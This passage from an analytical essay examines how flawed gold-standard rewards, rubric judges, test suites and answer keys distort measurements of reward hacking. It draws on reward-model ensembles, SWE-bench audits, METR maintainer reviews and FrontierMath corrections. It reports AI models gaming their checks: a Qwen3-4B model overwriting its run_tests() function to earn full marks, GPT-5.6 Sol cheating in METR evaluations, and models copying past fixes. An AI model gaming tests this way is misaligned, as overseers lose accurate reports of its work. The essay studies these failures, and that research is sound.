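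In an early follow-up, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) kept the synthetic design and tried to fix overoptimisation. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. With best-of-n selection, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain average was the only ensemble method that still showed overoptimisation, and it did so only with noisy labels.

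Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. It was much larger than the proxies and came from a different family of models, but all five proxies learned from its labels and so inherited its errors. In the two-layer model, averaging five proxies raises the expected gold score from 1.5 to 1.88 and W from 1.0 to 1.25. The improvement is real, but the gold score overstates it, and overoptimisation looks almost solved when W is still far below the proxy score. Flipping labels at random doesn't test for this, because random flips add to Z and don't change E. Human labellers also make mistakes in a consistent direction. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* seemed to prefer longer outputs.

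Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that averaging more and more reward models brings the resulting policy's true reward to the level that training on the gold reward would achieve. They assume that the reward models' errors average to zero, and they leave systematic bias to future work. In the synthetic design, this assumption may be roughly true for errors measured against the gold model, but it is false for errors measured against what people want, unless the gold model is itself unbiased. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that ensembles are more robust than single reward models, especially when their members differ from pretraining onwards, but that policies could still exploit them when all the members made similar errors. It also reports that reward models with the same pretraining data are less diverse, so an experiment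 that relies on two of them may understate reward hacking.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the original question with larger models. Their gold standard was a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), so extra data soon brings little benefit. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 increases √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. (A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

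Using Llama for the gold model and Qwen for the proxies reduces the errors they share from pretraining. But the gold model produced every label, so the proxies still learn its errors from the labels. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work. Their law describes how much a learner can gain from M comparisons, as judged by whoever made them, and the theory behind it doesn't depend on who that is.

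The gold standard in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is less independent, and a result in the paper may depend on it. The paper studies reward models that give a verdict in words, some after writing out their reasoning and others immediately. The gold model is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with votes as the labels. It then labelled pairs for smaller Qwen3 judges, which in turn trained Qwen3 story-writing models.

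The judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the gold model on existing stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained the better writers, according to the gold model. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the gold model's rating of the writer peaked at 961 with the immediate judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. By the end of the main run, the writer trained with the reasoning judge had dropped to 501. (These are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, computed from head-to-head comparisons.)

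The gold model also answers immediately, and the researchers trained it with the same method as the immediate judges. Those judges may therefore share more of its errors, and their writers may have learned to score well with this gold model rather than to write better stories. Raychev and colleagues say that their ranking depends on the gold model they used, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

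### Rubrics and separate judges

In recent experiments with rubrics, the proxy's labels no longer come from the gold standard. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks, where GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the gold score. On the medical benchmark, the gold score of their largest model (8 billion parameters) rose to 31.2% at about step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

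This gold standard is much more independent of the proxy than those in the synthetic designs. GPT-4o-mini didn't learn from Claude's labels, the judges came from different companies, and the test prompts and their rubrics differed from the training ones. Yang and colleagues still say that the gold judge "is not ground truth". They argue that a fixed bias in the judge would cancel out between tests, so it couldn't explain why the gold score fell, but they admit that this doesn't rule out errors that change as the policy changes. They also looked at the answers themselves, which readers can check without trusting either judge. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer on the science benchmark ran into the length limit.

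Both judges use the benchmark's criteria, so neither scores anything the criteria omit. If they also make some of the same mistakes, the gold judge will accept some of the empty answers, and the real decline is steeper than the measured one. The evidence that hacking occurred is therefore strong. The paper is named for its remedy, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step. The evidence for this remedy is weaker on the medical benchmark, where it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average late gold score by about 2 points. A modest change in the gold judge's errors could produce that difference, but the 7-point gain on the science benchmark is harder to explain that way.

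*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training judges with the majority vote of a panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76–82% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the panel rejected 15–21% (medicine) and 19–28% (science) of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. These shares didn't rise during training. The researchers describe the panel as a stronger reference but not ground truth. They chose GPT-OSS-120B because it agreed with the panel most among the candidates, but high agreement can come from shared mistakes as well as from accuracy.

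Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. The language models he tested matched the human labels about 70–74% of the time. If two such models made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only about 60% of the summaries. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from errors in the human labels, since two models that are right will both differ from a wrong label. But Gehrmann concludes that the models rely on similar features in the text.

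Researchers can avoid relying on a gold model by deliberately introducing errors into the training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed whose designers inject known biases into the judge, so they can check whether a policy exploits them. This works only for the biases they thought to inject.

### Checks against people

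The most direct way to find the gold model's errors is to ask people about the optimised responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised a series of policies against a reward model, some much more strongly than others, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with their preferences.

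The reward model in that test was the proxy, not a gold standard. But Gao and colleagues' gold model is also a reward model trained on human comparisons, and the proxies push responses towards whatever it scores highly. People's judgements of those responses could therefore differ from its scores in the same way. The summarisation team also found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human on ordinary comparisons. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that a reward model's accuracy correlates only weakly with the resulting policy's performance and may not fully reflect overoptimisation.

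Researchers usually check gold models on ordinary responses. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. The gold model in the two-layer example would agree with W on about 80% of random pairs, so 79% agreement is compatible with an error as large as the one assumed in that example. Votes measure a story's quality imperfectly, so some of the disagreement may not come from errors in the gold model. Raychev and colleagues say that their figure doesn't establish agreement with people on stories written after optimisation.

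*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a check on a gold model that helped to clean human preference data. The gold model kept the labels it agreed with and reversed the others. People agreed with 84% of the labels it kept and 88% of those it reversed, and adding a second reward model raised these rates to 86% and 92%. With an older reward model instead, the rates were only 69% and 57%. These are good results for cleaning data, but nobody had optimised the responses against the gold model or against a proxy trained on its labels.

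*AlpacaFarm* comes closer to testing the whole synthetic design, because it compares training on simulated feedback with training on human feedback. Its simulated annotators reproduced overoptimisation, and the paper reports that the simulation is effective for choosing between models. However, the best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback, and the human check relied on just 13 crowdworkers.

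When human judgements are scarce or noisy, Afrin and Shihab suggest comparing the judges with two separate measures of quality. With only one measure, its noise enters every judge's estimated error and is indistinguishable from an error the judges share. If the two measures make independent mistakes, their noise cancels when researchers compute the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. Independence is more plausible if the measures work differently, as an exact checker and a language model do. Two closely related language models would share mistakes, which would again look like errors the judges share.

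### The case for synthetic labels

The synthetic design allows measurements that would be impractical with human raters. For their best-of-n experiments, Coste and colleagues generated up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all with the proxy and gold models, which took about 700 hours on a single GPU. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 17 years of full-time work to rate all 12.5 million. People would need to rate only the selected answers, but experimenters have to repeat the selection for many values of n, proxies and dataset sizes. Yang and colleagues faced a milder version of this constraint, because their gold judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

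The design also fits the question that Gao and colleagues asked. Their proxy learns from the gold model's labels, much as a proxy in ordinary training learns from people's labels. In both cases, the proxy learns imperfectly from a limited number of examples, and optimisation exploits the difference between the proxy and the source of its labels. As in the closed-world reply, claims about that difference hold even if the gold model's scores are a poor measure of writing quality.

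The values of α and β are less likely to carry over to human labellers. The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies and labels every pair with perfect consistency. People disagree with one another, and their preferences may be harder for a network to learn than another network's. A proxy trained on human labels could therefore reach its peak earlier than the fitted curves predict.

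## When test suites and answer keys serve as ground truth

Programming and mathematics look like the best case for a true reward. A computer scores a program by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones, and it scores the answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with a key. The result is a pass or a fail, and anyone who doubts it can run the check again. Nobody has to train a network to imitate human taste, as with a gold reward model, or decide how many units of insulin count as much as a hospital visit.

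Developers also train language models on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method's reward signals are narrow, though people often assume it is robust against reward hacking because those signals are objective. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

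A checker can fail in three ways. Suppose a shop asks for a program that removes duplicate addresses from its mailing list, and a checker runs the program on five sample lists. The checker rejects correct work if it requires the output to be in alphabetical order, which the shop never asked for. It accepts wrong work if the program crashes on an empty list and none of the five samples is empty. And it accepts unwanted work if the program handles every list correctly but is too tangled for the shop's programmers to maintain. Better sample lists would fix the ordering problem and catch the crash, but they wouldn't reveal the tangled code, because it doesn't affect the output.

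### A model that replaced its own test

One training experiment shows how much a result can depend on the test suite. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard problems from Leetcode, a website for practising coding interviews. The environment scored each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which contained all the test cases for the problem. The prompt mentioned run_tests() but didn't tell the model it could replace the function. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), the new version overwrote the original, and the model earned full marks as long as the new version raised no error.

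Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every run, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards it hacked 79% of the time. Some of its replacement functions did nothing. Others printed the results without checking them, or tested only the easy examples from the problem statement.

The researchers counted a response as reward hacking if the program passed the check the model had written but failed the full set of Leetcode tests. The full tests were therefore the ground truth, so errors in them would change the labels.

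| Did the model replace the check and pass its own version? | Did the program pass the full tests? | Label | What it could be if the full tests were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | reward hacking | a correct program that the tests wrongly reject |
| yes | yes | correct, with an attempted hack | a wrong program that the tests fail to catch |
| no | yes | correct | a wrong program that the tests fail to catch |
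| no | no | incorrect | a correct program that the tests wrongly reject |

In about 14% of responses, the trained model replaced the check but also passed the full tests. This figure limits how wrong the 79% hack rate can be. Suppose the full tests rejected half of all correct programs and accepted no wrong ones. The 14% that passed would be half of the correct programs, another 14% would have been miscounted as hacks, and the real rate would be 65%. If instead all the programs in the 14% were wrong and the tests were too weak to catch them, the real rate would be 93%. Even with errors this large, there would be no doubt that training produced the behaviour.

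The definition also ignores why the model wrote a check. Programmers often write a few tests of their own, and a model that did so honestly would count as a hacker if its tests missed a mistake in its program. Because of this concern, the researchers tried other prompts. When the prompt explained that run_tests() checks the test cases and raises an error if any fail, the hacking rate was about 21%. They ran this version only once, so the drop from 79% may be partly chance, but it suggests that the hacking rate depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

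The full tests mattered more when the researchers tried to prevent the hacking. They built a monitor that flagged hacks by the definition above and subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. Hacking fell to about zero, and the model solved more new problems than one trained without the loophole. But the monitor relied on the full tests, the gold standard, to identify hacks during training, and the researchers used the same kind of test to determine which problems the model had solved. If those tests share a weakness, a model can learn to exploit it without penalty and then receive credit for it in the final score.

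A small rate of wrongly accepted work can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. The researchers imitated a less accurate monitor by flipping some of its verdicts at random. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, a correct one earned 3.5, and a hack that the monitor caught dropped from 3.5 to 0.5. If the monitor missed one hack in ten, hacking earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. In one of the three runs with this monitor, hacking broke out despite the penalty. To make hacking worse than failing honestly, the penalty would have had to exceed 3.33 points instead of 3. With a penalty of exactly 3, any miss rate above zero favours the hack.

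### What audits found in widely used benchmarks

The Leetcode calculation used invented error rates. Audits of other benchmarks give some real ones.

SWE-bench is a set of programming problems drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with a reported issue that a programmer later fixed. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, then proposes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch must pass two groups of hidden tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch breaks nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

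OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

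Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem import a function named get_annotation, so a programmer who fixes the issue correctly but chooses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover features that the description leaves out. One description mentions a single issue with a function that computes roots in modular arithmetic, but the original programmer fixed three issues at once, and the tests check all three.

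The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, and a broken test makes failure more likely. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, which is still above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. Selecting problems that the model often failed also misses tests that accept wrong programs, because models pass those tests.

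The same 82 flawed problems account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose no model can solve them honestly. A model that solves 40% of the other 418 problems fails 333, and about a quarter of those failures are due to bad tests. A model that solves 95% of the 418 fails 103, and four-fifths of those failures are due to bad tests. The same benchmark problems could therefore have been a useful measure of weak models in 2024 and a poor measure of strong models in 2026.

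Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The test for one of these tasks requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions that this parameter was probably added in a particular release of the software, so its training data evidently included the project's history. Such a test can pass a model that has memorized the answer while failing a programmer who solves the problem from its description.

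OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgements, counting 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this second review put the count at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

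This audit also looked for weak tests, which let incomplete solutions through. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found only 4.1%. Models' scores also suggest that broken tasks don't always lead to failure. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Models can also pass sound tests by cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Whether accepting the copies was an error depends on what the test is for. A copied fix may satisfy a user who wants the issue fixed, but a researcher learns little from it about how well the model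 can program.

Answer keys in mathematics have turned out no more reliable. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits each answer as a small piece of code that a computer can check. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

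When an answer key is wrong, people who solve the problem correctly lose the point, and anyone who makes the same mistake as the key's author gains it. If many keys are wrong, all good solvers lose points, but they may lose them at similar rates. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The old keys were therefore a bad measure of how much mathematics the models could do, but still ranked the models fairly well.

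### What maintainers would accept

Even a perfect test suite would check only how code behaves. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide whether to merge a submitted change, also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to modify later.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared this judgement with automatic tests. Its *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's own staff judged the code, and they tested only one model.

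METR (2026) published the second comparison in March. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, which addressed 95 issues. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written the code, and METR asked them to review it as they normally would but to ignore missing tests. All the AI patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

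METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

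The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons reflect different failures of the tests. Some patches passed even though they didn't solve the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were too badly written to accept. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its patches didn't work. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure.

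The comparison is only limited evidence about the models. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The reviewers also worked without the automatic tools that maintainers normally use.

The maintainers' judgement is also an imperfect standard. They rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, even though a maintainer had previously approved each of the 47. They also rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the disagreements were probably over finishing touches. Test results are more consistent than people's judgements, but they can be consistently wrong. If the goal is code that a project will accept, the maintainers' decisions are a closer measure of it,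 despite the noise.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid work. It asked maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found wrongly rejected work in only one of 27 issues. This result is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4% because the two audits counted different things. OpenAI looked at problems that were hard for a strong model and counted those whose tests would reject some correct solutions. METR counted failed patches that were actually correct, and most patches that fail are wrong. With only 27 issues, the real rate could also be several times higher than one in 27.

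Training may widen the gap between passing tests and doing useful work. METR (2025) cites documentation as an example of work that is hard to test automatically, because it is ordinary prose. If developers train models on whatever a checker can score, the models may improve faster at that than at the rest of the job. The second comparison weakly supports this. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

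### Three scores for one model

Even with sound tests, somebody has to decide what to do with runs in which the model cheated. METR faced this choice in June 2026, when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep working. R&D World reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before.

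METR (2026) gives the result under three rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and runs are the same. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solving two honestly, failing two honestly and cheating on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20%, and its time horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the horizon must be longer. If the cheating runs are excluded, the rate is 50%, and the horizon is exactly this length.

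Each rule suits a different question. An employer who wants to know how much honest work the model will deliver should count cheating as failure. That rule may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures only how often the model can get past the checker. Discarding the runs can bias the results, since a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR lost data from some of its most informative tasks this way. All three rules count undetected cheating as success.

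METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Cheating is one reason to doubt the higher ones. Another is that, according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, so the suite provides very little evidence about longer work.

A model's score against an answer key can fall because answers are missing, even if its reasoning hasn't worsened. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, then tested it on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2% because the share of responses with a readable answer line fell from 90% to 10.9%. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, which often cut off the answer at the end. Among responses with a readable answer, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, though the second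 figure is based on only about 35 questions.

Sahoo and Shenk also defined a true reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 40%, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7.2% and wrong on about 3.7%, for an average of about 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while the true reward fell by less than 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. A client who came for an answer would judge the model by its accuracy, but one who would act on a wrong answer might prefer the true reward, which also reflects the large drop in wrong answers.

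### Whether checkers can be repaired

One can reply that people can repair a faulty checker, and that inspection settles whether a checker is wrong but not whether a value judgment is. Anyone who reads the modular roots problem can see that the description mentions one issue and the tests cover three. Two people with opposite politics will agree about that mismatch, but they may never agree about the political cost of early restrictions in the pandemic simulator, however closely they study the code.

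The reply is right about wrong answer keys and missing test cases, and these errors are also becoming easier to fix. OpenAI argues that flaws are easier to detect now because AI models can inspect tests, patches and failed attempts in depth. Epoch AI believed that most of the problems flagged in its AI-assisted review of FrontierMath were valid.

But past repairs have left many errors behind. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair, and three experts had approved each of the 82 problems that OpenAI later found to be flawed. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on it but also had a large share of broken tasks. Until someone checks the tasks, experimenters who use a benchmark can't know which results its errors affect.

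Reviewers who examine the same benchmark don't always agree on its flaws. OpenAI's engineers and its agent-assisted review differed by 49 tasks on how much of SWE-Bench Pro was broken. When the agent-assisted review named a type of flaw, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in only 74% of cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because OpenAI counts a description as inadequate if it omits a requirement that a reader couldn't reasonably infer, and programmers can disagree about what is reasonable to infer from the surrounding code. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since its own models look better if flawed tests explain their failures. It published some of the flawed problems in full, so readers can check those examples.

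The reply is weakest when a checker accepts unwanted work. Maintainers can agree that a patch works and still disagree about whether the code is good enough. A project could add automatic style checks, but somebody would have to choose the rules and decide how much breaking them should count against a working fix. These are the same kinds of choices that made the hand-written rewards debatable.

Formal proof comes closest to a checker without these problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and then a program designed to withstand deliberate cheating checks the proof. The remaining risk is that the Lean statement of a problem may not match the original. Fifty of the statements already existed in Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI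 system translate the other 18. It warns that these may contain errors and is seeking further expert review. If a translation is wrong, a model could prove something Erdős never asked, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. But the 18 statements are fairly simple, and an expert can compare each one with the original question without reading any of the proofs.

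## Which conclusions survive a flawed gold standard

If one of the 18 translated Erdős statements is wrong, the result on that problem is worthless, but the results on the other 67 are unaffected. Similarly, a flawed true reward undermines some of an experiment's conclusions but not others. Researchers use paired-reward testbeds to support four kinds of claim, each of which depends on different properties of G: that optimising one specification can damage another, that an agent's behaviour got worse, that it got worse suddenly, and that one remedy works better than another.

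### Two specifications in conflict

The claim that training on one reasonable reward can lower another requires only that G be a specification a sensible person might have written, even if G doesn't match what matters.

The glucose experiments support this claim whether one takes cost or health to be the true reward. In the first experiment, training on medical risk raised costs. Later researchers swapped the roles and found that training on cost damaged health.

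Without the word "reasonable", the claim would be trivial, because almost any two rewards conflict somewhere, and anyone can produce a dramatic fall by pairing a reward with its own negative. The experiments are interesting because the conflict arose in ordinary training, between two rewards that a competent designer might have chosen. To reject such a result, a critic would have to argue that no sensible designer would have written G, not just that G omits something.

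The claim is also modest, since it is only that this kind of damage can happen. Researchers built the nine pairs to study misspecification, so we can't use them to estimate how often the damage occurs.

### When a lower score means worse behaviour

To say that an agent's behaviour got worse, experimenters need G to track W only for the policies they compare. By the 2ε bound, a large enough fall in G means that W also fell, even if G is moderately inaccurate. This is why few people would dispute that blocking the ramp was worse. Smaller falls are weaker evidence, and one sensible gold standard can show a rise where another shows a fall.

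*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a clear example. Its author taught a small language model to play Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a secret word and learns after each guess which letters were right, then trained a copy to imitate a script that collects points under a flawed proxy. The copy won more games than the original model (64.5% against 53%) but took longer to win them, and it scored lower (0.207 against 0.245) on a graded measure that awards more for faster wins.

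The author treats the graded measure as the truth and counts this policy as a reward hacker. Someone who only wants to win would call it an improvement. If W is a weighted average of the two measures, with weight w on winning, the policy is better whenever 0.115w exceeds 0.038(1 − w), which happens when w is more than about a quarter. Nothing in the game determines what w should be.

A fall in G can also be due to chance. The same author withdrew an earlier "hacker" that had passed the test for hacking but then failed to replicate. When a researcher tries several candidates and keeps the one with the most striking result, that result is probably partly due to chance. The whole study used a single random seed, so the remaining examples also need to be replicated.

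A finding of no harm requires a more complete true reward than a finding of harm does. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested didn't lower the true reward as the networks grew. That is evidence only about what the true reward measures, and anything it omits could have deteriorated unnoticed.

### Sudden falls

Pan and colleagues worried most about the abrupt falls they call phase transitions. How abrupt a fall looks depends partly on the shape of G. Researchers have argued about the same problem in language models for several years.

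*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the trend from small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model adds numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

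Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 right, so on a 100-question test it would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family of models by keeping the models' answers fixed and changing only the scoring. With partial credit, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives full marks or none on a multiple-choice question.

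A true reward can likewise make a steady decline look sudden. Suppose G gives credit only if all five automated cars merge, and each car's independent probability of merging falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 as networks get larger. G drops from 0.59 to 0.17 to 0.03, losing most of its value in the first step, although the average number of stranded cars rises by only one at each step. An experimenter who counted stranded cars would see this steady increase and could anticipate further failures.

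The sharper measure may still be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and if W has a threshold, a smooth G will hide it. For example, average commute time hardly changes when one more vehicle gets stuck, even if that vehicle is an ambulance.

Some abrupt changes also persist under smooth metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and plotted performance against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On two collections of exam questions, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Improvement started suddenly at the threshold, but performance then climbed gradually.

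Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly agrees with both sides. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't, and the groups were still distinct under a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share in the successful group rose mostly gradually. An experimenter who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump at a size that depends on the random seeds.

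The same could be true of reward hacking. If the chance that an agent learns to block the ramp rises from 10% to 90% across five network sizes, a plot with one agent per size will usually show an abrupt change somewhere, and a second set of seeds could move that change to a different size.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. That debate concerns language models' test scores, not agents in traffic simulators, so it bears on phase transitions only by analogy. But it suggests that the abrupt fall on the highway is more trustworthy than the one in the pandemic simulator. On the highway, the car either merges or stops, and anyone can see the difference without computing G. In the pandemic simulator, the larger model imposes restrictions earlier, which is a matter of degree, so the sharpness of that fall probably depends more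 on how the true reward weights political cost. Plotting the behaviour itself over many seeds, such as the share of cars that merge, would settle more than another plot of G.

### Remedies depend on small differences

An experiment can show that one remedy beats another only if G ranks the remedies as W would. This condition is often much harder to meet than the one for showing harm, because the differences between remedies are much smaller.

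Laidlaw and colleagues tested up to six versions of one remedy, which penalises the agent for straying from the base policy. The versions differ in whether they compare the agent's actions or the situations it reaches, and in the formula for the penalty. The table gives differences in median true reward over five seeds. (In the language-model task, the true reward is a large reward model.)

| Task | Fall below the base policy after training on the proxy alone | Best remedy's gain over the base policy | Gap between the two best remedies |
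|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 55,100 | 1,130 | 100 |
| Pandemic | 17.31 | 2.02 | 0.44 |
| Glucose | 526,400 | 25,000 | 1,300 |
| Language model | 7.21 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Tomato gridworld | 3.51 | 3.31 | 0.10 |

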